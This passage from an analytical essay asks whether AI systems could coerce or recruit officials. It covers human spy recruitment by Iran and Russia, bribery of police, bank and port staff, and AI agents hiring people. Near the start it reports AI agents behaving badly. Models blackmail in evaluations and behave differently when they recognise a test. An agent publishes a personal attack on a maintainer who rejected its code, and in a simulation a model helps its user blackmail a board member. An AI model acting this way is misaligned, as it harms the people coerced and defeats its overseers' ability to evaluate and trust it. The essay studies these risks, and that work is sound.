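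Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on scenarios resembling the test, so their scores are weaker evidence of how they would behave elsewhere. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues say that Opus 4.5's score of 0% on their current tests does not guarantee safety everywhere. A model that never misbehaved in 100 runs, the number Anthropic used for each model in 2025, could still have a true rate of misbehavior of up to about 3%.

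A model might also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, report that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with this recognition. That is far below 96%, so the training seems to have done more than teach the model to spot the scenario. None of these scores covers other companies' models, or Claude models deliberately retrained to ignore their safety training.

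Melissa Graves, who teaches intelligence studies at The Citadel, a US military college, thinks a low blackmail rate could distract governments from the larger, separate problem of an AI system that is itself the insider. In *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (2026), she expects that a classified AI model probably won't blackmail an official, but it could still decide which reports an analyst sees and which to leave out of a summary. She wants agencies to recheck such systems regularly, much as they recheck staff who have clearances.

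### Coercion outside the laboratory

An AI agent has since tried to coerce a real person. A maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used programming library, rejected code from an agent running on OpenClaw, software that gives AI models broad access to a user's computer. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision, according to Lynch and colleagues. It published first instead of offering silence in return for cooperation, so this was not quite blackmail. The incident still shows that an agent can attack a person who blocks its work, in circumstances much less contrived than Kyle Johnson's.

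AI systems have also helped people make threats. In one of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file and helped its user blackmail a fellow board member into changing a vote. Training a model never to threaten anyone for its own ends does not necessarily stop it from helping a user do so.

Criminals have already used AI for extortion on a larger scale. Anthropic's threat intelligence report of August 2025 described a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the files instead of encrypting them, which is the usual ransomware method. Some demands exceeded $500,000. Claude helped choose which data to take, used the victims' financial records to decide how much to demand, and wrote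 alarming ransom notes.

Much of this work would make blackmailing officials labor-intensive for a human, who would have to read thousands of stolen files, find the few that could hurt somebody and estimate what that person would give to keep them private. The software was estimating the *H* in the blackmail condition. The same analysis of a ministry's mailboxes might produce hundreds of names.

The campaign, though, was an attempt to extort money from organisations. A hospital can discuss a demand with its lawyers and insurer, and paying may be legal, whereas an official would have to decide alone whether to commit a crime. Ransom payments are therefore weak evidence that officials would hand over secrets under the same pressure. Both kinds of victim, however, have the same reason to doubt that a thief will delete stolen files.

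### Faked pictures and recordings

A blackmailer no longer needs a real secret. The FBI warned in June 2023 that criminals were turning ordinary photographs from social media into sexual images and using them for extortion. In November 2024, Singapore's authorities said that more than 100 public servants, including ministers, had received emails with faked compromising images of themselves and a demand for $50,000 in cryptocurrency.

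A blackmailer who fabricates a secret doesn't have to find someone with something to hide, since anyone with a public photograph can become a target. But a fake secret is less useful to the blackmailer than a real one.

First, people may not believe the picture. Suppose exposure would cost an official $200,000 if people believed it, but there is only a 20% chance that they would. The expected harm from exposure is then $40,000. The threat is worth $20,000 instead of $100,000, using the earlier assumption that the chance of disclosure is 80% after refusal and 30% after compliance.

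The second is that paying one blackmailer does little to prevent disclosure, because anyone else can fake another picture. Silence is more valuable when the photographs show a real affair, since only a few people may have them. If complying lowers the chance that another fake appears only from 80% to 70%, the threat is worth just $4,000.

Those sums assume that officials are safe if nobody believes the accusation, which depends heavily on the employer. If a ministry suspends people's access for six months whenever an accusation arrives, a fake can do much of the damage of a real recording. The official might then give in to avoid an investigation, even though it would eventually clear them. An official who had a different affair from the one in a fake picture may also hesitate to report it, because investigators might discover the real one.

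Convincing fakes make real recordings easier to deny. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the "liar's dividend". If an official can plausibly blame AI for a genuine video, its release does less harm and a blackmailer has less leverage. The same excuse protects corrupt officials, and Alberto Kouri, the congressman on Montesinos's tape, would find the recording easier to deny today.

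Convincing fakes may make it easier to deny a real recording, but how much easier is uncertain. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested this "liar's dividend" in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, using real scandals and invented denials attributed to the politicians involved. Claiming that the story was misinformation won back some support when participants had only read about the scandal, but it largely failed when they had seen a video. Those participants had grown up trusting video, and such claims may work better on people who have seen many convincing fakes. Investigators can also check a recording against travel records, bank statements and witnesses, so a denial that satisfies voters may not satisfy an official's employer.

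## Directing recruits without meeting them

Once someone has agreed to cooperate, a handler has to set tasks, check the results, pay, and keep the recruit from panicking or talking. Two current campaigns show how much of this a handler can do by message. Iranian intelligence recruits Israelis through the messaging app Telegram, and Russian intelligence hires saboteurs in Europe the same way. As far as anyone has shown, people run both campaigns. But many of the recruits know their handler only as an online account, so an AI handler would face many of the same limits.

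### Iran's recruits in Israel

The first case to attract wide attention came in September 2024, when Israeli police arrested Mordechai Maman, aged 72. According to *Iran's Israeli spy network* (Crissy, 2026), the authorities alleged that he had entered Iran twice and promoted plans to assassinate the prime minister, among others. He told his interrogators that he didn't know what he would have done if the Iranians had turned up with a million dollars.

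Most recruits seem to start with much smaller tasks. IBTimes UK's *At Least 60 Israelis Have Now Been Charged With Spying for Iran* draws on a CNN investigation and statements from prosecutors and the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency. Iranian handlers send thousands of Telegram messages offering paid work. The first job might be to photograph a product in a supermarket, film a street corner or spray graffiti. People who do it are then asked to film military sites or follow someone, and in some cases to kill. Israeli officials call the campaign "Operation Money".

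A handler can use a trivial first task to find out whether the person exists, follows instructions and wants the money. The CIA officer Burkett describes would learn this over months of meetings, but the Iranian handler learns it for a few dollars and can drop anyone who doesn't reply.

One soldier's indictment describes how much a handler can gain from such a relationship. Military prosecutors charged him on 29 October 2026, according to Arab 48's *اتهام جندي إسرائيلي بالتجسس لصالح إيران* (2026). They allege that he was in contact for about a year with a handler he knew was Iranian, who paid him in cryptocurrency. He allegedly reported his unit's activity, the army's alert levels and the coordinates of bases, and photographed interceptor missiles and American refuelling aircraft. He also allegedly passed on details of friends and commanders, knowing that the handler would try to recruit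 them, and told the handler about a Telegram group for Israelis about to join the army.

That last allegation matters most for a digital actor, because a handler with no physical presence in Israel had found someone who could describe his comrades from daily contact better than any stolen database would.

Other cases also involve soldiers. In March 2026, prosecutors charged Raz Cohen, a reservist in the Iron Dome missile defence system. Ynet News' *Four IDF soldiers arrested over suspected spying for Iran* reports the arrest of four active-duty soldiers and a separate investigation of civilians suspected of making and testing explosives for Iranian handlers. On 8 May, prosecutors charged three soldiers and a civilian with documenting military facilities and critical infrastructure, according to Shafaq News' *Israel arrests six over suspected spying for Iran*. The four soldiers arrested may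 include some of the people charged on 8 May.

The sums that prosecutors describe are mostly small.

| Alleged task | Recruit | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filming military headquarters, recording near hospitals, spraying graffiti | A 14-year-old | $1,170 | Paid |
| Giving the location of an Iron Dome battery | A reservist | $1,000 | Paid |
| Killing his commander | Another reservist | $33,000 | Offered, but he did not do it |
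| Travelling to Iran | The soldier charged in October | $200,000 | Offered |

The reservist who did not kill his commander had allegedly already filmed the Shin Bet's headquarters and several army bases. Crissy describes another man, Vladislav Victorsson, who allegedly hid money and set vehicles on fire for his handler and then agreed to consider a killing. Smaller tasks can evidently lead people to much more serious ones, but a recruit's willingness to film a base is poor evidence that he will commit murder.

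At least 60 people were indicted between 2023 and May 2026. The Shin Bet says that in 2025 it thwarted 120 Iranian espionage incidents, that prosecutors indicted 25 Israelis and foreign residents, and that recruitment attempts rose by 400% on the year before. The indictment count is firmer than the incident count, because the agency is reporting its own success and one recruit can presumably account for several incidents.

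Later totals are higher. Shalev (2026), in *שמעתם עליהם כשנעצרו בחשד לריגול בשירות איראן. מה קרה להם מאז*, reports that Israel had arrested nearly 100 people in two years on suspicion of spying for Iran. Prosecutors had filed 197 indictments since 7 October 2023, but that number covers all enemy services. Courts had sentenced only eight people, most of them for contact with a foreign agent, a lesser offence than espionage. The longest sentence was thirteen and a half years. Some cases had been closed and most had not reached a verdict, so much of what is known about these recruits is still allegation. Shafaq News reports that police detained six more people in November 2026, including a soldier, and that five of the six had dealt with their handlers through a Telegram group called "The Agents".

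### Recruits who volunteer, and recruits who lie

A thousand dollars is far below the minimum bribe that the earlier worked example gives for even a fairly small risk of prison. One explanation is that some recruits misjudge whom they are working for. Lakacho Demsash, charged with photographing the home of the former prime minister Naftali Bennett, told investigators that he had answered job adverts on Telegram and assumed his employers were criminals. According to i24NEWS's *בשב"כ זיהו*, he said he realised his mistake only when he saw the bodyguards. A defendant has reason to claim this, but it is plausible, since recruiters on Telegram can hide that they work for Iranian intelligence.

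Other recruits know what they are doing. i24NEWS reports that the Shin Bet has found Israelis who approach Iranian contacts on their own initiative and offer to work for money. Unlike many of the volunteers in Herbig's data, they evidently did not need to go through an embassy. An AI system could also open an account for volunteers to contact, but it would lack Iran's reputation for paying, which is partly why people offer Iran their services.

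Volunteers and job seekers can also cheat their handlers. Demsash said he was in debt and had wanted to swindle his. Sagi Haik, a 19-year-old charged in April 2026, allegedly told his handler, falsely, that he served in military intelligence. Prosecutors say that Asaf Shitrit, whom Haik allegedly recruited, used AI to forge documents describing secret Israeli and American plans to attack Iran. Doron Bukhobza, an electronics technician, told an Iranian contact that he had access to the nuclear reactor at Dimona, and received money for several tasks. He got three years in prison under a plea deal, according to Ynet's *צילמו אתרים תמורת כסף*.

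A handler who could visit Haik's base or watch his face might have caught the lie sooner. The Iranian service can use its spies, analysts and other recruits to check a document, yet at least some of its handlers seem to have kept talking to people who were making things up. An AI system working alone would have fewer sources to check a document against.

### Russia's recruits in Europe

Since the invasion of Ukraine, Russian intelligence has been paying people in Europe to burn warehouses, photograph railways and paint slogans on buildings. Journalists and researchers often call these recruits "disposable agents". The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research foundation in the Netherlands, and the think tank GLOBSEC keep a list of incidents. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) reports 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026, with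 172 known perpetrators.

About 95% of the 172 recruits had no formal tie to Russian intelligence. Money motivated all but one of them, including those who also supported the Kremlin. Like the Iranian handlers, the Russians start with small sums for simple tasks, then pay more for more serious ones, in some cases major arson or explosives attacks. Forty-four of the recruits had criminal records and eleven were under 18. Around half did not live in the country they attacked. They travelled in, did the job, usually for a few hundred euros, and left.

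Another 26 had clear pro-Kremlin views, and all but one knew whom they were working for. They generally took on more ambitious attacks and were paid more, often several thousand euros. Dylan Earl, who led a group that burned down a London warehouse storing equipment for Ukraine, had approached Russian intelligence himself.

The handlers change their story to suit the audience. In January 2025, vandals sprayed anti-Muslim graffiti on several Islamic sites in London. ICCT links this to Russian-backed Telegram channels that posed as right-wing extremists and offered £100 for videos of vandalism against mosques. In another case, after a recruit failed to burn down a house, handlers offered a reward in a white supremacist group for attacking it, falsely claiming that people of colour lived there. Language models are very good at producing such tailored stories, and someone who hears one from a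 seemingly like-minded stranger has little reason to suspect Russian involvement.

Whether these recruits are disposable is disputed. Schuurman (2026), in *Mapping Russia’s covert low-level agent networks in Europe*, studied 145 of them and found that more than a third had taken part in several operations and more than a quarter had worked in several countries. He also mapped their contacts, and intelligence officers appear to sit at the top and pass instructions through handlers and intermediaries, so that each recruit knows very little about the rest of the network. This should let Moscow deny involvement, but officers sometimes dealt with recruits directly. *Russia’s low-level agents*, the journal article presenting this research, concludes that such lapses limit Moscow's ability to claim ignorance.

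The intermediaries confuse the recruits as well as the police. In OCCRP's *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’*, a source at a German security agency says recruits often don't know whether they are working for organised crime or a secret service.

### Twenty million advertisements

Reporters from Vot Tak, an independent news outlet, posed as job seekers to find out how the recruiting works. The Insider's *Telegram recruiters seek saboteurs in EU countries* summarises the results. The adverts promised an "easy side job", but in private messages recruiters openly discussed arson and sent price lists. One offered $1,500 to burn a NATO military vehicle in Lithuania, and others offered $3,000 for attacks on Ukrainian-linked sites in Poland and Latvia. They wanted video as proof. According to UNN's *Russia recruits agents in the EU via Telegram, WhatsApp, and Discord*, Ukrainian military intelligence also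 gives a range of $1,500 to $3,000 per task and says recruits are paid once someone has confirmed the result.

Vot Tak also counted more than 20 million adverts with concealed offers of sabotage in job-search chats since the start of 2026. Its map of the chats covers 1 January to 1 June and credits TGStat, a service that collects statistics on Telegram. The figure counts posts, so an advert that a program pastes into a thousand chats is counted a thousand times, and many of the accounts posted in bulk and disappeared within days. An advert for an "easy side job" doesn't mention arson, so calling all 20 million offers of sabotage means extrapolating from the few recruiters whom the reporters contacted. Ukrainian military intelligence repeats the number, but may have taken it from Vot Tak.

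The count shows how easy it has become to put an offer in front of strangers, but it is very little evidence of how many accept. Court records are better evidence. Vot Tak found 25 sabotage convictions in Ukraine in 2026. Nineteen of them mentioned recruitment through Telegram, as did 14 of 22 verdicts in terrorism cases. The Ukrainian security service says it has documented more than 1,400 crimes commissioned by Russia since 2023, about 800 of them in 2025.

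### Why the known recruits are junior

Neither campaign is publicly known to have recruited a minister, general or senior civil servant. The Israeli suspects include conscripts, air force technicians, religious students, a teacher and a 13-year-old boy whose handler asked him to photograph an Iron Dome battery. The European suspects are mostly ordinary people who needed money.

These cases don't show that a handler on a screen can recruit only people like this. The recruiters mostly advertised where people look for casual work, so they were unlikely to reach generals. Russia also had little need of generals, because a teenager with a can of petrol could do what it wanted. Kinga Redlowska, an expert on illicit finance, says in RUSI's *Russia’s ‘disposable’ saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026) that even failed attacks create fear, drain security resources and test how governments respond.

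Iran's aims were more ambitious, since prosecutors describe plots against ministers and a nuclear scientist, but its handlers still chose a method suited to finding many people in debt. A buyer posing as a consulting firm's client used a different method to reach Korbein Schultz, an analyst with a Top Secret clearance, so online contact can still produce recruits with valuable access.

Arrest figures also understate the recruitment of officials, because passing on information leaves almost no evidence compared with a crime like arson. Suppose a campaign recruits 950 people for visible tasks such as arson and 50 officials who pass on information, and police catch 40% of the first group and 4% of the second. Police would then arrest 380 saboteurs and two officials. Officials would make up 5% of the recruits but only about 0.5% of the known cases, and anyone who studied the arrests would think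 the campaign had recruited almost no officials.

Some evidence suggests that sabotage, at least, is undercounted. Of the 41 incidents ICCT added when it updated its list, 29 had taken place before its second round of monitoring began and only came to light later. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 and rarely identified the people responsible.

*Dismissing Russian Agents as ‘Disposable’ Misses How Espionage Works* (The Moscow Times, 2026) points out that Soviet services gave untrained recruits simple tasks in the hope that some would develop, and a few became very valuable. One was Masaji Shii, a Japanese prisoner of war whom the Soviets recruited and sent home, where he first reported by radio and later became a linguist with US Army counterintelligence. On this view, the people caught setting fires are the recruits who failed, and those who succeeded have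 not yet been identified.

The warning is reasonable, but it is not evidence that the successes exist, because the same reasoning would apply if there were none. The Shii case also suggests a limit on remote handling, since once Shii looked productive, the Soviets gave him a KGB officer, Yuriy Rastvorov, who handled him in person.

The two campaigns are therefore good evidence that a handler who works only online can get photographs, arson and some useful military information from people with little to lose. They are weak evidence about whether senior officials could be recruited this way, because neither campaign seems to have seriously tried.

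### The handler's work that AI could do

Much of a remote handler's work is writing messages to answer questions, send reminders, haggle over payment and reassure people who are having second thoughts. AI systems can do this at any hour and with thousands of people at once, and Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments suggest that they would do it persuasively. One expert remarks in RUSI's *‘Disposable’ operatives for hire are a new menace for western countries* (2026) that a handler need not be in the recruit's time zone.

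*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes a British criminal case in which Jaswant Singh Chail told a companion chatbot on the app Replika, in December 2021, that he was an assassin and meant to kill the Queen. The chatbot called this "very wise", and when he doubted that he could do it, it told him he could. Police arrested him with a crossbow in the grounds of Windsor Castle. The judge found that the chatbot's words were part of the reason he acted. The case shows that a fairly simple program could keep up the resolve of someone who already wanted to act, which is a large part of what a handler does between tasks. It doesn't show that a chatbot can talk an ordinary official into a crime, because Chail was mentally ill and already intent on the plan.

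Translation may matter even more. Vot Tak found the sabotage adverts in Russian-language chats in more than 20 countries, and the largest group of recruits in ICCT's data came from former Soviet states. Poverty and old acquaintances explain some of this, but language probably does too. A handler who writes only Russian can recruit a Ukrainian refugee in Warsaw much more easily than a Polish railway engineer, even though the engineer has better access. Good machine translation removes most of the language barrier.

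Some results are easy to check automatically. Software can compare a video of a burning vehicle with local news reports, so the handler doesn't need to trust the recruit. But the same software can also generate a video, and recruits who want to cheat can now fake a fire as easily as Shitrit allegedly faked war plans. Russian intelligence sometimes sends a person to check instead. After the attempted arson of a Lithuanian manufacturer of military equipment in September 2024, a Cuban citizen went to assess the damage, according to ICCT.

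A handler would find it harder to verify stolen secrets than to confirm that a recruit set a fire, because telling whether a stolen plan is genuine often requires knowing most of it already. An AI system could look for contradictions with public information or with other stolen files. This would catch a careless forgery but might miss one written by someone whose job is to write real plans.

### Loyalty and rescue

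Judging whether a recruit is loyal is harder still. Vot Tak's reporters obtained price lists and targets from recruiters who believed they were talking to job seekers, and an undercover police officer could do the same. Soviet handlers had this problem with another Japanese prisoner of war, Mitsuhashi Masao, who reported to them by radio while working for the Americans. An AI system can remember every message and might notice when a story changes. But most people sometimes contradict themselves, and a trained officer with a prepared story may do so less than a frightened official. No published test measures how well AI systems can tell the two apart.

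How much loyalty matters depends on the task. A handler who hires an arsonist can pay after the fire and never deal with that person again. A handler who relies on a colonel to give a particular order on a particular night has no second chance if the colonel has been talking to counterintelligence.

A handler also has to deal with recruits who are about to be caught. States can offer them refuge or drop criminal cases against them, which money can't easily buy. The three men who blew up a railway line in eastern Poland in November 2025 immediately crossed back into Belarus. ICCT also found several criminals who vanished from Russia's wanted lists and reappeared in Europe as saboteurs, which suggests that Russia rewarded them partly by dropping its own cases against them. An AI system could pass on such offers if a state directed it, but not if it had no owner.

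Many recruits work without a promise of rescue. A teenager who films a barracks for $1,000 has probably not thought about extradition. An official with a family, a pension and some knowledge of how spies get caught is much more likely to ask what happens if things go wrong, and a digital actor without a state behind it would have no good answer.

### AI agents that already hire people

AI agents have begun to hire humans openly. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets an agent search for workers by skill and location, post a task and put the payment in escrow, where the platform holds it until the work is done. Escrow could make it easier for strangers to agree on whether payment or work comes first, at least for legal work. The site's page *Hire humans for any task* advertises more than 787,000 profiles, although not every profile necessarily represents someone who will turn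 up. Krook points out that an agent can also hire people through ordinary freelance sites if a user gives it a login and a credit card.

A few reports describe real use. An agent helping to run a convention noticed that the beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more, according to Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks*. Reece Rogers, a WIRED reporter, offered himself for $5 an hour and earned nothing in two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. No agent contacted him, so he applied for jobs himself. An agent called Adi offered $110 to deliver flowers to Anthropic as an advertising stunt. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours and then emailed him.

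Adi's persistence is a reason for caution about the persuasion experiments. An AI system may argue better than a champion debater but still put people off by not noticing when to stop.

Two studies examined the listings systematically. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 that were publicly visible on 20 February. Ninety-nine had arrived through channels meant for software rather than through the website, and the median pay was $25 per worker. The number posted by autonomous agents may differ, because people can also use those channels and agents can use the website. Workers could not tell which posters were agents, because the platform labelled all 99 as human.

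The market also seems to deliver much less than it advertises. Thirty-seven of the 303 listings were marked as completed, but 35 of those had no record of anyone filling the job. One of the researchers applied for a harmless task, did it, sent proof and was never accepted or paid.

*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) looked at what evidence employers demanded. Of 779 genuine task listings from 31 May, almost all on RentAHuman, 37.1% required photographs, 26.6% video and 30.9% proof of identity. Nearly half involved acting in the physical world. The platforms labelled 72 of the posters as agents or bots, but these used only 20 different names. More than half of all the listings had already been cancelled, and two rival sites were almost empty.

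Remote employers who can't supervise a worker ask for much the same proof as the recruiters on Telegram, and honest and dishonest agents have the same reason to ask for it. Some of the listings were clearly dishonest, such as the requests Mehta and Deshkumar found for fraudulent accounts and for people to pose as someone else. They also found 12 listings that paid a median of $10 for inspecting or verifying things. Seven simple screening rules would have flagged 52 listings with one false alarm, but the platform wasn't using such rules.

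Krook worries that an AI system could divide a plan among several hired people, each doing something that looks innocent without knowing the plan's purpose. His scenarios are hypothetical.

A digital actor might more realistically hire a stand-in to meet an official who insists on meeting in person. RentAHuman already lists attendance at in-person meetings among its jobs. The stand-in would know little, which would limit what they could reveal but also make it hard to answer the official's questions. Employers on RentAHuman don't reliably fill their jobs, so a digital actor with the same difficulty might find nobody to attend the meeting.

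## Which state functions are most exposed

What a recruiter gains from an official depends on what that official can do without anyone else's agreement. A police officer can look up a name alone, but a general who wants to send troops into the capital needs hundreds of people to obey. Five questions help to compare the functions of a state:

- How many people must agree to the act? Each extra person could refuse, ask for more money or report the plan.
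- Can someone do it from a desk? A digital actor can ask for a file and receive it over the same phone, but it needs another human to open a gate or drive a lorry.
- Can the recruiter check the result? A handler who can't may end up paying for forgeries.
- How well does the employer pay and vet its staff? People with less to lose accept smaller bribes.
- Can anyone reverse the harm? A bank can sometimes recall a transfer, but nobody can make a criminal forget a witness's address.

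The table applies these questions to one act in each of nine functions. The ratings are the author's judgement from the evidence cited.

| Function and act | People needed inside | From a desk? | Can the recruiter check? | Pay and vetting | Reversible? | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police and population databases: look up a person | One | Yes | Often | Modest pay, uneven vetting | No | High |
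| Payment systems: send false transfers | One, with skilled outsiders | Yes | Yes | Weaker at contractors | Partly | High |
| Customs and ports: release a container | One to several | Partly | Yes | Uneven | Rarely | High |
| Telecommunications: hand over a customer's records | One | Yes | Often | Often low pay | No | High |
| Courts and licensing: change an order or grant a permit | One to several | Yes | Yes | Judges better paid than clerks | Often, on appeal | Medium |
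| Power and water control rooms: interrupt supply | One to several | Partly | Yes | Uneven | Supply yes, injuries no | Medium |
| Legislatures: change the result of a vote | Several to many | No | Yes | Good pay, little vetting | By a later vote | Medium |
| Military units: turn troops on the government | Many | No | Yes | Vetted, but junior pay is modest | Often not | Low |
| Nuclear weapons custody: remove or arm a weapon | Several | No | Hardly | Strictest vetting | No | Very low |

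Acts within the same function can deserve very different ratings. One soldier with a phone can report a base's coordinates, as some of Iran's recruits in Israel allegedly did, so military information is far more exposed than command of the troops. One legislator can leak a confidential briefing without having to win a vote in the legislature.

The ratings for telecommunications, power and water are the least certain, because they rest on how companies usually organise the work rather than on documented bribes. A control room operator may be able to cut a district's supply single-handedly, but customers notice at once and colleagues can usually restore it. In a well-designed and well-maintained plant, automatic safety equipment also limits the damage an operator can do.

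### Police files at €250 a name

Selling a database search is one of the easiest things a corrupt official can do. The official types a name, reads the screen and sends the buyer the result.

Mark M. joined the Dutch police in 2009 as a detective. The AIVD, the Dutch intelligence service, refused him a security clearance, so the police moved him to traffic duties. But nobody withdrew his access to BlueView, an internal search system, and according to NL Times he made more than 28,000 searches in it. A PONT Data&Privacy case summary says that between August 2011 and September 2015 he regularly looked up people and investigations he didn't need for his work, and warned outsiders about the investigations. DutchNews' *Police ‘mole’ who leaked case files to underworld gets five-year jail term* (2018) reported that suspects paid for "subscriptions" to his information. He earned at least €80,000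 from them, or roughly €1,600 a month. M. said the searches were a hobby and the unexplained money came from loans, but a court sentenced him to five years in prison.

Other sellers charged much less in total. Prosecutors said an Amsterdam officer held a sort of consultation hour in his car and asked €250 for each name he searched (NL Times, *Amsterdam corrupt cop "deliberately positioned by underworld", Prosecutor suspects*, 2019). In Belgium, police employee Duygu C. looked up dock workers and suspects in drug cases for her cousin, who sent her the names on Snapchat. She said he had paid her €1,100, half of what he received (The Brussels Times, *40 months imprisonment for ex-police criminal informant*).

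An AI system with a few thousand dollars could afford any of these people, and many buyers could judge the information they bought, since a suspect knows whether his own file is accurate. But the sellers didn't deal with strangers online. Duygu C. was helping a relative, and Mark M. worked through an intermediary, Marco S., who received three years in prison. These cases are strong evidence that a single official can leak a police file for little money, but rather weak evidence that the official would sell it to an unknown account.

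Some officials hand over their logins instead of looking up files themselves. In July 2026 a Brazilian court convicted Felipe Coelho Lopes, who worked for prosecutors in the state of São Paulo, in a case about leaks to the PCC, one of Brazil's most powerful criminal gangs. The court found that he had supplied his credentials, which let suspects prepare for arrests and searches, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Justiça condena servidor do Ministério Público e mais dois* (2026). A login is more useful to an AI system than a single lookup, because the system can then read thousands of files without asking the official for each one.

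Someone who wants state data may be able to buy it without recruiting an official. In January 2024 Brazil's Federal Police raided a group that sold monthly subscriptions to data from federal systems. It had about 10,000 subscribers, who made some 10 million queries a month, according to A Gazeta do Acre's *Grupo invade sistemas federais para vender dados a facções e policiais* (2024). Its users included gang members and police officers. Officers got free access if they sent a photograph of their official identity card, which meant identifying themselves to criminals. The data covered many public figures and authorities, so a recruiter with a subscription could also have used it to look up officials.

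The Dutch police seem to have found corrupt officers mostly by starting from the buyers. Officers who examined a Tilburg car dealer's computer found 15 hidden PDF files, which led them to Mark M., according to NL Times' *Former cop gets 5 years in prison for leaks, money laundering* (2020). An anonymous tip exposed the Amsterdam officer. NL Times also reports that police stopped a car in Utrecht in February 2023 and found police data on a phone inside, and that prosecutors have since accused an officer of selling the data. An official who sells to one careful buyer could go undetected for much longer.

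### A R$15,000 bribe and an R$813 million theft

C&M Software is a private Brazilian company that connects banks and other financial firms to the central bank so their customers can use Pix, the national instant payment system. In the early hours of 30 June 2025, thieves used C&M's systems to empty accounts that some of these firms kept at the central bank.

Police traced the break-in to João Nazareno Roque, a 48-year-old junior developer at C&M. According to press reports summarized in Apura Cyber Intelligence's *Ataque bilionário ao sistema financeiro* (2025), someone approached Roque in a São Paulo bar in March and paid him R$5,000 for his login. In May he received another R$10,000 for entering commands that gave the group remote access, bringing the total to about $3,000. The English edition, *Multi Million Dollar Attack on the Brazilian Financial System* (2025), adds that a motorcycle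 courier brought the cash and that Roque received his instructions in shared online notes.

Thieves made the first fraudulent transfer from the account of BMP, a financial firm, at 2:03 a.m. By 7:04 they had made 166 transfers to 29 companies and 79 people, taking R$541 million. The central bank's settlement system accepted the transfers because they carried valid digital signatures and there was enough money to cover them. The system's designers had left fraud checks to the firm sending the payment, and the thieves were sending payments in BMP's name.

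The Federal Police later put the total stolen from all the firms at more than R$813 million ($151 million), according to the news site The Brazilian Report. That is about 54,000 times what Roque was paid.

The comparison understates what the theft required. Apura infers from Roque's statements that at least five people took part, spent months planning and knew the payment system in detail. They may also have needed other people's credentials. To get the money out, they needed companies and individuals willing to receive it and someone to convert it into cryptocurrency. Roque's price was low partly because he sold only the first step. He may not have known how much the thieves expected to take, and they might have tried another employee if he had refused.

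Four members of the group gave Roque instructions by phone, and he said he did not know the criminals personally, according to Pati and Hessel (2025). An AI system could probably have written those instructions. It would have had to replace the man in the bar and the courier, perhaps with a job advert and a cryptocurrency payment, which Roque might have trusted less than a stranger with cash.

BMP learned of the theft at about 4 a.m., when an employee of another bank called to ask about a transfer of R$18 million. BMP recovered R$160 million within days. Police in São Paulo soon blocked R$270 million linked to the scheme, according to the Associated Press' *Police in Brazil arrest suspect over $100M banking hack* (2025), and the authorities later froze up to R$640 million in assets. Correio Braziliense (2025) reported that in October the Federal Police set out to make 26 more arrests, some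 abroad. Much of the harm was therefore reversible. But to stop the theft, the central bank disconnected C&M, which interrupted Pix at nearly 300 institutions, most of which had lost nothing.

The case shows that people outside a state's own staff can expose it too. Roque's employer connected hundreds of firms to the central bank, though he was not an official and had no rank that would have drawn a recruiter's attention.

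### Containers at Antwerp and Rotterdam

Traffickers who ship cocaine to Antwerp or Rotterdam still have to get it out of the port. One way is to hide bags of the drug in someone else's container and send a team into the terminal to fetch them. The team may need port workers to let it in, tell it where the container is and move the container somewhere accessible. Traffickers have to pay each of these workers, and any worker might reveal the operation.

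Europol, the EU's police agency, described a method that needs less inside help in its 2023 report *Criminal Networks in EU Ports*. A driver could collect a container by presenting its reference code. If an employee at a shipping company, terminal or haulage firm sold the code, traffickers could send a driver before the real customer did. Europol estimated that, in a few years, traffickers had used stolen codes to move at least 200 tonnes of cocaine through the two ports. Customs officers were unlikely to find the drugs by chance, since European ports inspect only 2% to 10% of containers.

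Selling a container code does badly on nearly all five tests. One employee can do it from a desk without touching the container, the buyer finds out within hours whether the code works, and the cocaine is soon on sale. Many of the people who could see the codes worked for private firms, whose staff the state doesn't vet as it vets customs officers.

Both ports have since been replacing the codes with digital permissions that the shipping line passes to a particular company. This leaves fewer people with something to sell, which probably helps more than raising the pay of everyone who used to see the codes. Belgian customs seized about 44 tonnes of cocaine at Antwerp in 2024, down from more than 110 tonnes in 2023. The drop isn't good evidence that port staff had become harder to bribe, because traffickers may have moved to other ports or hidden the drugs better.

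The port cases also show the limits of this kind of power. Traffickers can get particular containers past the state for years without being able to set customs policy, close the port or dismiss its director. They also rely on nearby drivers, warehouses and gangs. An AI system that bought the code for a container would still need to hire a driver to collect it.

### The two-person rule and separation of duties

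A two-person rule means that an action requires two authorised people. Separation of duties assigns different stages of a process to different people. For example, one employee might enter a payment and another approve it.

A Brazilian court case shows how separating the stages can help. In March 2021, criminals altered a Bahia judge's order to pay R$286,272 to the state treasury, so that the money would go to one of their own accounts. They had fraudulently obtained a digital certificate in the name of a court employee with administrator rights, which let them put the false order into the case file. Another court employee, Elisonete Souza dos Santos, checked the file before the order went to the bank and noticed that the payee and account number had changed, according to *Homem é condenado na Bahia por invadir sistema da Justiça Federal* (Ribeiro, 2026). No money left the account. As far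 as the reported judgment shows, the criminals hadn't bribed anyone, but her check would have worked just as well against a corrupt colleague.

A simple calculation shows why a second person can help so much. Suppose each of 50 staff has a 1% chance of secretly working for a recruiter, independently of the others. If any of them can act alone, there is a 39.5% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) that the recruiter has at least one.

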